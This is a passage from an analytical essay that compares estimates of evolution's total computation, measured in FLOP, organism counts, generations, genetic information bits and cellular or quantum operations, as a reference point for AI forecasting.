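We can also count a group that includes our ancestors and many of their relatives. The table uses the same 1.4 FLOP/s per synapse and assumes modern population sizes throughout each group's history, except for the last row, which uses the effective period of 415 million years.

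| Animals counted | Basis | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Human lineage | Six stages | 1.4 × 10^35 |
| All wild mammals | 7 × 10^22 FLOP/s for 200 million years | 4 × 10^38 |
| All land vertebrates | Mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians | 8 × 10^38 to 10^40 |
| All vertebrates | Mostly fish, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for 360 million years | 5 × 10^40 |
| All animals except people | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP/s for 415 million years | 6 × 10^41 |

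The range for land vertebrates comes almost entirely from reptiles and amphibians. Eukaryote Writes Blog gives 10^11 to 10^14 of each, and Ray suspected that the neuron count at the upper end was too high.

Counting all mammals instead of just our ancestors raises the total about 3,000-fold, even though mammals have existed for only a third of the period. Going from vertebrates to all animals raises it only about twelvefold. Ray's higher count of fish neurons would put vertebrates alone at 2 to 7 × 10^41 FLOP, which would also raise the total for all animals. Leaving out worms and insects, on the grounds that they are too distantly related to us, may therefore change the answer surprisingly little.

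Each row estimates a different quantity. The lineage-only count estimates the computing done in the populations whose genes we inherited. It is also the computing an engineer would need to simulate the brains in a rerun of evolution, if the engineer already knew which branch to follow at every split. Nobody knows this, and the count leaves out the other species that helped make that branch successful.

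The counts for mammals and vertebrates are useful to an engineer who already has a good starting design. For example, someone who could build a working fish brain might ask how much computing evolution did between the first fish and us, including all the vertebrate branches that led elsewhere. Cotra's version starts from a far simpler nervous system, so it needs the larger total.

The whole-biosphere count is the right one for estimating how much computing all nervous systems have done. It also suits an engineer who plans to search as nature did, without knowing which branches are worth keeping. None of the counts allows for the possibility that Earth was unusually lucky. People can ask the question only on a planet where some branch succeeded, however unlikely that was.

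## Counting lives, generations and genetic information instead

A total in FLOP may be a poor measure of how much searching evolution did, whichever animals we include. Natural selection depends on which animals survive and how many offspring they leave. Thinking hard about where to find food doesn't give an animal's species any extra genetic variants for selection to act on.

A nematode that lives for five weeks at Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s does about 3 × 10^10 FLOP, while a person does about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years. Each life is one trial of one genome, and the result is the number of offspring. If we want to know how many variants evolution tested, counting FLOP gives the person about 30 trillion times too much weight relative to the nematode.

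This objection applies only when people use the total to measure the search that produced human intelligence, as the evolution anchor does. For that purpose, we could instead count organisms, generations or the information that selection has built up in genomes.

### How many creatures have lived

In a 2004 book about the mind, the computer scientist Eric Baum made a very rough estimate of how many creatures have ever existed. Shulman and Bostrom give his range as 10^30 to 10^40, while a review of the book by Palermo (2020) gives about 10^35. Baum wanted to show that evolution couldn't have worked by brute force, trying every possible genome. Each position in DNA has four possible bases, so a stretch of 66 bases has 4^66 possible sequences, or about 5 × 10^39. Even 10^40 creatures could barely have tried them all, and most genes are far longer.

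For animals with neurons, we can make our own estimate from the nematodes. With Cotra's 10^21 alive at any time and ten generations a year for 600 million years, the number of lives is

10^21 × 10 × 6 × 10^8 ≈ 6 × 10^30

which is near the low end of Baum's range. Using 5.3 × 10^20 nematodes and the 415 million years that allow for smaller populations in the past, it falls to about 2 × 10^30. Unlike the total in FLOP, this count depends on how long animals live. If most worms died within a few days of hatching, there would have been about ten times as many lives.

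The high end of Baum's range makes sense only if "creatures" includes single cells. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells) alive today, about as many as all the nematodes that have ever lived. Crockford and colleagues' 2023 study of primary production estimates that 10^39 to 10^40 cells have ever existed.

Whether those cells belong in the count depends on what the search was for. Shulman and Bostrom note that molecular evolution may have accounted for much of the selection in Earth's history, and that engineers can skip it because computers run on electricity. If the important discoveries for intelligence are in the structure of nervous systems, only the last several hundred million years matter. Baum disagreed, arguing that some earlier developments were relevant too, because the way genes are organised is itself a useful representation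 that made later searching easier.

### Generations in one line of descent

Far fewer generations separate us from the first animals with neurons. The table uses the same stages as the estimate of our lineage's computation, with guesses for the average time between generations.

| Stage | Length (million years) | Years per generation | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small worm-like animals | 80 | 0.1 | 8 × 10^8 |
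| Fish | 145 | 2 | 7 × 10^7 |
| Early land vertebrates | 175 | 3 | 6 × 10^7 |
| Early mammals | 135 | 1 | 1.4 × 10^8 |
| Primates | 58 | 5 | 1.2 × 10^7 |
| Hominins | 7 | 25 | 2.8 × 10^5 |
| Total | 600 | | 1.1 × 10^9 |

About three-quarters of the generations were worms. If the worms bred once a year instead of ten times, the total would be about 4 × 10^8 generations. Hominins account for less than a thousandth of the generations in either case, although the human brain evolved much of its size in that time.

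Generations measure how many rounds of selection had to happen one after another. A larger population tests more variants in each round but doesn't add rounds. The number of generations is therefore a better guide to how long a rerun of evolution would take than to how much computing it would need.

### How many bits selection can add

Biologists use bits to measure the information that evolution has added to genomes, which counts of lives and generations don't measure. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Selection adds information to a genome when it makes some DNA sequences more likely than they would be by chance. If it reliably picks one of the four bases at some position, it adds two bits.

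The geneticist Motoo Kimura was one of the first to describe natural selection as accumulating genetic information, in 1961, according to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*. A simple argument gives a limit on how fast this information can grow. Suppose two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed. Choosing one child in eight takes three yes-or-no answers, so selection can add at most three bits per generation. If the parents have four children, the limit is one bit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used the one-bit limit for mammals in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, traces this kind of argument to Kimura. In 1995 Worden derived an even stricter limit, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation.

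The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer for animals that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G sites, each either right or wrong, and an animal's fitness is the number of right sites. Each generation produces twice as many offspring as the population can hold, and the fitter half survive.

Take a population in which three-quarters of the sites are right, and suppose first that it reproduces without sex. All new variation then comes from mutation. A random mutation is three times as likely to spoil a right site as to fix a wrong one, so M mutations per genome lower the average by M/2 sites. They also make the offspring differ from each other, which gives selection something to work with. Keeping the better half raises the average by about √M sites, once we include variation left over from earlier generations. The net gain is

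√M − M/2

The population's gain is largest at one mutation per genome, where it is half a site per generation. At four mutations the gain is zero, and beyond that the population gets worse. So without sex, the limit is around one bit per generation, however long the genome is.

Sex produces variation in another way. A child gets each site from one parent or the other at random, so some children inherit more than their share of right sites and others fewer. Shuffling doesn't lower the average, because it only moves existing sites around. If a fraction f of the sites are right, the spread among individuals is about √(f(1 − f)G). Selecting the better half then gives a gain of roughly

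0.62 × √(f(1 − f)G) sites per generation

The gain is about 2,700 sites for a genome of 100 million sites, three-quarters of them correct. It grows with the square root of the genome's length.

### Applying the limits to the human line

To compare these limits with our own history, we need to know how much genetic information there is to explain. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, start with the size of the human genome, about 700 megabytes. At least 7% of it is under purifying selection, meaning changes there usually reduce fitness. That gives at least 49 megabytes, or about 4 × 10^8 bits, enough to store the text of about 80 average English books.

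At one bit per generation, a line of descent would need 4 × 10^8 generations to gain this much information. That is close to the lower estimate of the number of generations since the first animals with neurons, so even the slow limit allows just about enough time. But over the 280,000 generations since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, the same limit allows a gain of only 35 kilobytes.

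MacKay's limit for sexual reproduction is far looser. For a genome of 4 × 10^8 sites, the gain is up to about 6,000 sites per generation. Starting from a random genome, with half the sites right by chance, the population could get every site right in about 50,000 generations, or 1.25 million years at 25 years per generation. Human evolution involved nothing like this much change, since humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA. The model only shows that the rate of information gain need not have been a bottleneck.

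Two of the model's assumptions favor sexual reproduction. The first is that selection perfectly separates the fitter half from the rest, whereas survival in nature often depends on chance events such as a flood or a passing predator. The second is that a right site helps by the same amount whatever the rest of the genome is like. Real genes interact, so a variant that is useful in one animal can be harmful in another, and shuffling can break up combinations that work well. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* accepts the square-root result for random mating and perfect selection, and suggests that Worden may have made assumptions that rule this case out.

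### A more general limit

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a limit that doesn't depend on MacKay's assumptions. It measures information by comparing how a population is likely to evolve with and without selection. Where selection has determined a stretch of DNA, a second population evolving under identical conditions would end up with the same sequence, while elsewhere the two populations' sequences would probably differ.

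The most information a population can gain in one generation is

k × N × C

where N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequal the animals' chances of reproducing are:

C = Σ x w log₂ w

Here x is the share of the population with a given genotype, and w is that genotype's expected number of offspring relative to the average. If half the animals leave twice the average number and the rest leave none, C is ½ × 2 × log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A sexual population of 10,000 could then gain up to 20,000 bits per generation.

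This limit is N times higher than the early ones because Kimura and Worden assumed that selection acts with certainty. A new variant is guaranteed to take over at once only if no animal except its carrier reproduces. That is extremely unlikely to happen by chance, and most of the selection goes into forcing the variant to spread in this way. Weak selection only makes a variant more likely to spread over many generations, and Hledík and colleagues found that it can add as many as N bits with the same amount of selection that adds one bit when selection is at its strongest.

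One of their examples resembles our own species, with an effective population of 10,000 and a C of only 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, which over a million generations would be enough to fill a tenth of the human genome. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions can undo earlier gains. The table applies each limit to the hominin line.

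| Limit | Most per generation | Most in 280,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Four children, two survive | 1 bit | 35 kilobytes |
| Sixteen children, two survive | 3 bits | 105 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' example | 600 bits | 21 megabytes |
| MacKay's model with sex | about 6,000 sites | all 49 megabytes |

Selection also has to maintain the genetic information it has built up, since mutations keep damaging it. An older rule, which seems to be wrong for sexual populations, limits a genome to about 1/μ useful sites, where μ is the chance of a mutation at each site per generation. For humans μ is about 10^-8, so the rule allows 10^8 sites, or 25 megabytes, which is lower than Peck and Waxman's simple count. An addendum to *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reports that a simple simulation with sexual reproduction didn't match the post's result. When Wei Dai rewrote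 the program, the amount of information the population could keep grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Hledík and colleagues give the same relationship for weak selection when mutations are common in the population.

They also simulated 1,000 sites in a population of just 40. Selection shifted the odds at each site so slightly that it added less than a tenth of a bit per site, but together the sites held 88 bits. A genome could therefore hold a lot of information in places where biologists can't detect selection.

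### Why the genome's information is hard to measure

Counting selected sites can also give far too high a figure. Peck and Waxman show this with a well-known model of evolution in which every site affects how useful every other site is. A population starts with a random genome and acquires one beneficial mutation after another until no single change would help. With L sites, this takes only about ln(3L − 1) mutations, or about 17 for a bacterium with five million sites.

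At that point, any change at any site would reduce fitness, so all five million sites are under purifying selection. Counting two bits per site gives ten million bits. But selection has changed only about one site in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is as random as it was at the start. Real genes interact less strongly than this, but some of the 49 megabytes may still be random sequence that selection preserves but did not shape. Hledík and colleagues add that the sites under detectable selection probably hold less than two bits each, because other sequences could often serve the same function.

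Baum's estimate of the useful information in the human genome is lower. Palermo reports it as about 10 megabytes, or 8 × 10^7 bits. Dividing the estimate of 1.4 × 10^35 FLOP for our lineage by this figure gives about 2 × 10^27 FLOP of neural activity per bit. Much of that information is about livers, bones and immune systems, so the figure per bit about the brain would be higher. The ratio doesn't measure how much computation a bit needs, because much of the neural activity may have had no effect on which genes survived.

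### What it costs to test a brain

These measures differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, and they answer different questions.

| Measure | Rough size | What it is a measure of |
|---|---|---|
| Neural computation of all animals | 10^41 FLOP | The cost of running every nervous system |
| Cells that have ever lived | 10^39 to 10^40 | How often life has copied a genome, nearly always without neurons |
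| Animals that have ever lived | 2 to 6 × 10^30, from nematodes alone | How many bodies with neurons selection has tested |
| Generations in the human line | 4 × 10^8 to 10^9 | How many rounds of selection came one after another |
| Information in the human genome | 10 to 49 megabytes | How far selection has shaped the result |

Shulman and Bostrom's reason for counting neurons is also a reply to the objection about trials. A computer can change a simulated genome with very little computing, but testing the resulting brain means running it. Counting organisms gives the number of tests, but not how much computing they would take.

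The two measures fit together easily for nematodes:

6 × 10^30 lives × 3 × 10^10 FLOP per life ≈ 2 × 10^41 FLOP

This is Cotra's total for 600 million years, with the time divided into lifetimes. On this view, the person's 10^24 FLOP means that testing a human brain for a lifetime would take as much computation as testing 30 trillion worms, not that one human life did as much searching as 30 trillion worm lives.

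I find the reply convincing for an engineer who wants to repeat the process, but it doesn't make FLOP a measure of how much evolution learned.

 That is a separate question, and the count in bits answers it better.

The reply also assumes that each test lasts a lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that a good test might need far fewer operations than simulating an animal's neural activity over its natural life, since programmers often develop AI in very abstract settings, such as simple games or symbolic mathematics. If one minute of activity were enough to judge a worm, the nematode total would fall by a factor of 50,000, to about 4 × 10^36 FLOP. An engineer could also score each candidate on many abilities at once, instead of waiting to see how many offspring it leaves.

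In nature, much of an animal's lifetime neural activity probably did little to test whether its nervous system worked better than others. When a patch of soil dries out and kills every worm in it, the worms with better nervous systems die with the rest. Shulman and Bostrom make the related point that animals that die young in dangerous environments have little time to benefit from being able to learn.

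How much computation a shorter test could save depends on the ability being tested. A few seconds may be enough to see whether a worm backs away from a poke, but seeing whether a child can learn a language takes years. At 10^15 FLOP/s, each simulated year would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

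## Computation before and outside neurons

Life existed for about three billion years before neurons evolved. The totals in FLOP exclude any computation from that time, and any that cells other than neurons have done since. Bacteria, plants and fungi have no neurons, and neurons are rare even among animal cells. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the number of living animal cells at between 4 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26. If between 2.6 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^23 neurons are alive, as the animal counts suggest, only one animal cell in 80 to 500 is a neuron.

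### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by using motors to turn several corkscrew-shaped filaments. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments bundle together and push the cell forward. When some turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which points it in a new random direction. The cell drifts towards food by tumbling less often when conditions are improving, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

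Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. CheY with phosphate attached makes the motors turn clockwise. Food molecules that bind to the receptors slow the enzyme, so the cell keeps swimming straight. Other enzymes add or remove chemical tags on the receptors, which gradually cancels the effect of any steady concentration. The tags therefore act as a short memory, and the cell tumbles less only if there is more food now than a few seconds ago.

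A program could imitate this with three numbers: receptor activity, the amount of CheY with phosphate attached, and the number of tags. If each update takes ten operations and the program updates every number ten times a second, it needs 300 FLOP/s. This is a guess, but like the estimates for worms, it is based on a simple program that reproduces the behaviour.

Landenmark and colleagues use a figure of 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes. If that many had each done 300 FLOP/s for three billion years, the total would be

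5 × 10^30 cells × 9.5 × 10^16 seconds × 300 FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10^50 FLOP

which is about a billion times Cotra's figure. It is far too generous, because many bacteria don't swim and many of those deep in sediment barely grow. But if only one in a million did this much, the total would still be 10^44 FLOP. To match Cotra's 10^41, the average cell would need to do just one operation every eight weeks. Once we count cells without neurons, microbes dominate the total under almost any assumption.

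### Genes, memory and the parts of a synapse

Cells also process information by switching genes on and off. *E. coli* can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but it uses glucose first. When there is no lactose, a repressor protein binds to the DNA near the genes for the lactose-digesting enzymes and keeps the cell from copying those genes into RNA. When lactose is present, a substance made from it binds to the repressor, which then releases the DNA. A second protein helps start the copying, but it binds to the DNA only when glucose is scarce. The cell therefore makes the enzymes in quantity only when it has lactose and lacks glucose, like an electronic circuit that responds to one particular combination of inputs.

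Animals have thousands of genes under this kind of control, and many of them produce proteins that switch other genes on or off. This is how cells with the same DNA become skin, muscle or nerve. Cells other than neurons may also have something like memory. In *Nikolay Kukushkin discusses his book, ‘One Hand Clapping’* (Middlebrooks, 2025), a neuroscientist says that kidney cells form memories of what happens to them in the same way as neurons. A kidney cell may still store much less than a neuron, even if the mechanism is the same.

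Many parts of a synapse are also older than neurons. Choanoflagellates, the closest living single-celled relatives of animals, have versions of the proteins that release chemical signals at synapses and of the proteins that hold receptors in place on the receiving side. Some also have channels that open when the voltage across the membrane changes, like those that produce spikes in neurons. The first neurons combined parts that single cells had long used for other purposes.

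### Counting the letters of DNA

Landenmark and colleagues tried to measure the processing in all cells. For each group of organisms, they multiplied the number of cells by a typical genome size. This gave a total of 5.3 × 10^31 megabases of DNA in the living world, give or take 3.6 × 10^31. A megabase is a million base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Plants have about two-thirds of the total, prokaryotes have most of the rest, and animals have less than 1%. Prokaryotic cells outnumber plant cells by about 200 to 1, but the average plant genome is nearly 2,000 times as long.

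To use a gene, a cell first copies it into a related molecule, RNA. The enzyme that does this moves along the DNA at about 30 bases per second. Landenmark and colleagues treat each copied base as one operation and measure the rate in nucleotide operations per second, or NOPS:

5.3 × 10^37 bases × 30 per second ≈ 1.6 × 10^39 NOPS

They describe this as the potential computing power of the biosphere if cells were copying all their DNA at once. Nobody knows how much DNA is in use at any moment. Active *E. coli* use about a quarter of their genes, and the share in nature is probably much lower.

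A bigger problem is that the calculation multiplies the speed of one enzyme, thirty bases per second, by the total number of bases. This assumes that a separate enzyme is working at each base, but a single enzyme covers roughly 35 bases, so that many wouldn't fit.

The published rate would also require an impossible amount of energy. *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) estimates that the enzyme uses roughly 10 kT, or 4 × 10^-20 joules, per step. At that energy, 1.6 × 10^39 steps a second would take 6.6 × 10^19 watts, about 500 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If living things spent all the energy they capture on copying DNA, they could copy about 6 × 10^33 bases per second. The true rate must be lower still, which puts it at least 250,000 times below the published figure.

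### Counting atoms

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues against singling out neurons. When a child learns, brain activity changes the brain itself, so it makes sense to count the brain's operations and ignore the heart's. In evolution, the DNA changes, and an animal's neural activity affects the DNA of later generations only through how well the animal survives and breeds, which also depends on its heart and gut. The essay concludes that a true upper bound must cover whole organisms and their surroundings, down to the molecules.

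This is a fair description of natural selection, but it is less convincing as a claim about what an engineer would have to compute, because an engineer can test a brain without simulating a heart.

The essay's estimate starts with 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, and multiplies by 10^6 to cover other life and the environment. It allows one calculation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds:

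10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60 FLOP

The essay prints 10^40 atoms and a total of 10^70 FLOP, but multiplying its factors gives 10^44 atoms and 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt use the corrected total and suggest that the printed one is a typo.

They also call the factor of 10^6 arbitrary, and a comparison of masses shows how much depends on it. Ten billion people weigh about 7 × 10^8 tonnes, so a million times as much is 7 × 10^14 tonnes. That is 350 times the mass of all living things, which Landenmark and colleagues put at 2 × 10^12 tonnes, but only a two-thousandth of the mass of the Earth's water. Counting only living matter would lower the total to about 3 × 10^57 FLOP, and including all the water would raise it to 2 × 10^63. (Nuño Sempere's objection about the cost of simulating an environment raises the same question of how much to include.)

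One calculation per atom per second is even harder to defend. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, because atoms vibrate quickly. One calculation per atom at each step would give 10^75 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt add that the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms, since the program must also calculate how the atoms affect each other.

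### A ceiling from quantum physics

Kurian uses the Margolus–Levitin theorem to work out how fast living matter could compute under the laws of physics. The theorem limits how quickly a physical system can change from one state to another completely distinguishable from it. Each change takes at least πħ/2E, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. With the energy of one ultraviolet photon, a system could make about 10^15 such changes per second.

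Kurian then applies this to protein fibres that give cells their shape. These contain tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. Kurian's group found evidence that, even at room temperature, many tryptophan molecules can share a single photon and emit light faster than one molecule would alone, an effect called superradiance. Kurian treats changes in these shared states as logical operations, at up to 10^13 per second for each fibre. With 465 billion tonnes of carbon in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), a billionth of a gram of carbon per cell and 100 fibres per cell, the rate is

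4.65 × 10^26 cells × 100 fibres × 10^13 per second ≈ 4.7 × 10^41 operations per second

This gives about 7 × 10^58 operations over the age of the Earth. Kurian's published figure is 10^60, which fits the paper's conjecture that life's total is roughly the square root of the 10^120 operations possible in the observable universe.

The ceiling assumes that cells use superradiance to compute. The experiments measured how efficiently the fibres fluoresce, which doesn't show that any cell's behaviour depends on superradiance. Cells also couldn't get enough energy to run at this rate. If each operation took one ultraviolet photon, all eukaryotes together would need about 3 × 10^23 watts, over two million times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Kurian calculates that a human brain working at the maximum rate could give off up to 10^5 watts, compared with the 20 watts a real brain uses.

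Kurian estimates that neurons alone perform 10^25 operations per second, the same rate as Cotra's estimate. Kurian's calculation is based on the estimated mass of animals' brains and uses 2 × 10^22 neurons, at least ten times fewer than the animal counts suggest. It assumes each neuron performs 1,000 operations per second, based on how fast a neuron can spike. Simulating a neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take 1.2 million FLOP/s.

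### Four answers for one worm

We can't add these totals to the neural one, because an "operation" means something different in each. The table applies all four methods to a nematode that weighs 0.7 micrograms and has about 1,000 cells, each with two copies of a 100-million-base genome.

| Count | What one operation is | One worm, per second | Published rate, per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
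| Cotra | An arithmetic step in imitating a nervous system | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| Landenmark and colleagues | Copying one base of DNA into RNA | 6 × 10^12 | 10^39 | none given |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | Updating one atom | 10^17 | 10^44 (from its factors) | 10^60 |
| Kurian | A change of quantum state in a protein fibre | 4 × 10^18 | 10^41 | 10^60 |

Every row describes the same activity in the worm. Its neurons consist of atoms and contain DNA and protein fibres, so adding the rows would count that activity several times. The two totals of 10^60 agree only by chance.

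There is also no obvious way to convert operations in cells into operations in brains. Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation* treats building a protein as a computation, and reports that attaching one amino acid takes less than ten times the energy of the Landauer limit. If each attachment counts as one operation, a cell performs several hundred thousand times as many operations per joule as a human brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s. But this doesn't make the cell a better computer, because attaching an amino acid is a different operation from adding up signals at a synapse.

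It would make more sense to measure every cell as the chemotaxis estimate does, by how many operations a program needs to reproduce what the cell does. Somebody would still have to decide which of a cell's activities count. Ahuja and Schmidt could find no clear line between information processing and everything else, and wondered whether even decay and extinction might qualify. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) avoids counting operations by defining biological intelligence as how efficiently a system searches for solutions. That may be a better way to compare a cell with a brain, but it doesn't give a total to compare with 10^41.

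### Whether earlier evolution can be skipped

People who use the total as a guide to building AI have a reason to leave out other cells, because engineers can skip the evolution of a cell's energy supply. Shulman and Bostrom cite Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, for the view that the key insights lie in nervous systems. Legg argued in 2008 that people could therefore repeat evolution's progress much faster and with less computation, but he accepted that evolution's full resources were far greater than people could match. Counting only animals with neurons reduces the number of trials from at least 10^39 cells to a few times 10^30 animals.

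Baum's case for counting some of the earlier work is based on how evolution searches. Most random changes to DNA do nothing useful, but once a genome has genes that stand for whole structures, a small mutation can produce a meaningful change. Baum's example, which Palermo quotes, is a gene called *ey* that in effect means "build an eye here". In 1995, biologists in Walter Gehring's laboratory switched this gene on in other parts of developing fruit flies, and the flies grew eyes on their wings and legs.

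With genes like these, mutations could produce longer legs, a shell or a bigger brain without each feature having to evolve from scratch. Baum also suggested that introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt genes, may help sexual reproduction swap useful pieces intact. He noted that evolution took billions of years to produce Hox genes, which control where each part of the body forms in an embryo. An engineer who starts with neurons but no such genome might therefore face a much harder search than animal evolution did.

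Baum gives an illustration of how much the search method matters. For the 80 million bits that he attributes to our genome, a method that could find the best program of n bits in n^4 trials would need

(8 × 10^7)^4 ≈ 4 × 10^31 trials

That is about 7 to 20 times the number of nematodes that have ever lived, but a tiny fraction of the number of cells. Whether this supports counting the cells depends on the exponent, which is hypothetical. If it were 3.8 instead of 4, the nematodes would be enough.

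The long time before Hox genes appeared is also weak evidence. They probably appeared around the same time as early nervous systems. For much of the billions of years before that, there was too little oxygen for animals to live, so not all of that time counts as evolutionary search for Hox genes.

### What would decide between Legg and Baum

Both positions could be partly right. Engineers can clearly skip metabolism, because electricity does the same job. It is less clear whether they can use little computation to replace the way genomes organise the search for better brains. Current AI models are some evidence that they can, since developers train them without anything like a genome. But people chose the designs and training methods, so these models don't show that an artificial evolution starting with simple networks could succeed without a genome.

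Researchers could test this more directly by evolving simulated nervous systems with three kinds of genome: one that lists every connection separately, one with reusable instructions written by a programmer, and one with reusable instructions that evolved in a long earlier run. If the programmer's instructions worked as well as the evolved ones, Legg's position would look stronger. Baum's position would look stronger if the evolved instructions did far better, even after counting the computation used in the earlier run.

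Comparing living animals is less decisive because the flatworm-like common ancestor of octopuses, crows and elephants already had both neurons and a well-organised genome, so we can't tell which made it easier for intelligence to evolve. Shulman suggests that this ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, and that we may see this only because we descend from it.

Comb jellies might provide better evidence. If they evolved neurons separately from other animals, neurons appeared twice within a fairly short time after three billion years without any. This would suggest that neurons were easy to evolve once animal cells had the right parts, and that much of the difficult evolution happened earlier, as Baum's view would predict. But the timing could also be explained by more oxygen and larger bodies, which an engineer wouldn't need to wait for.
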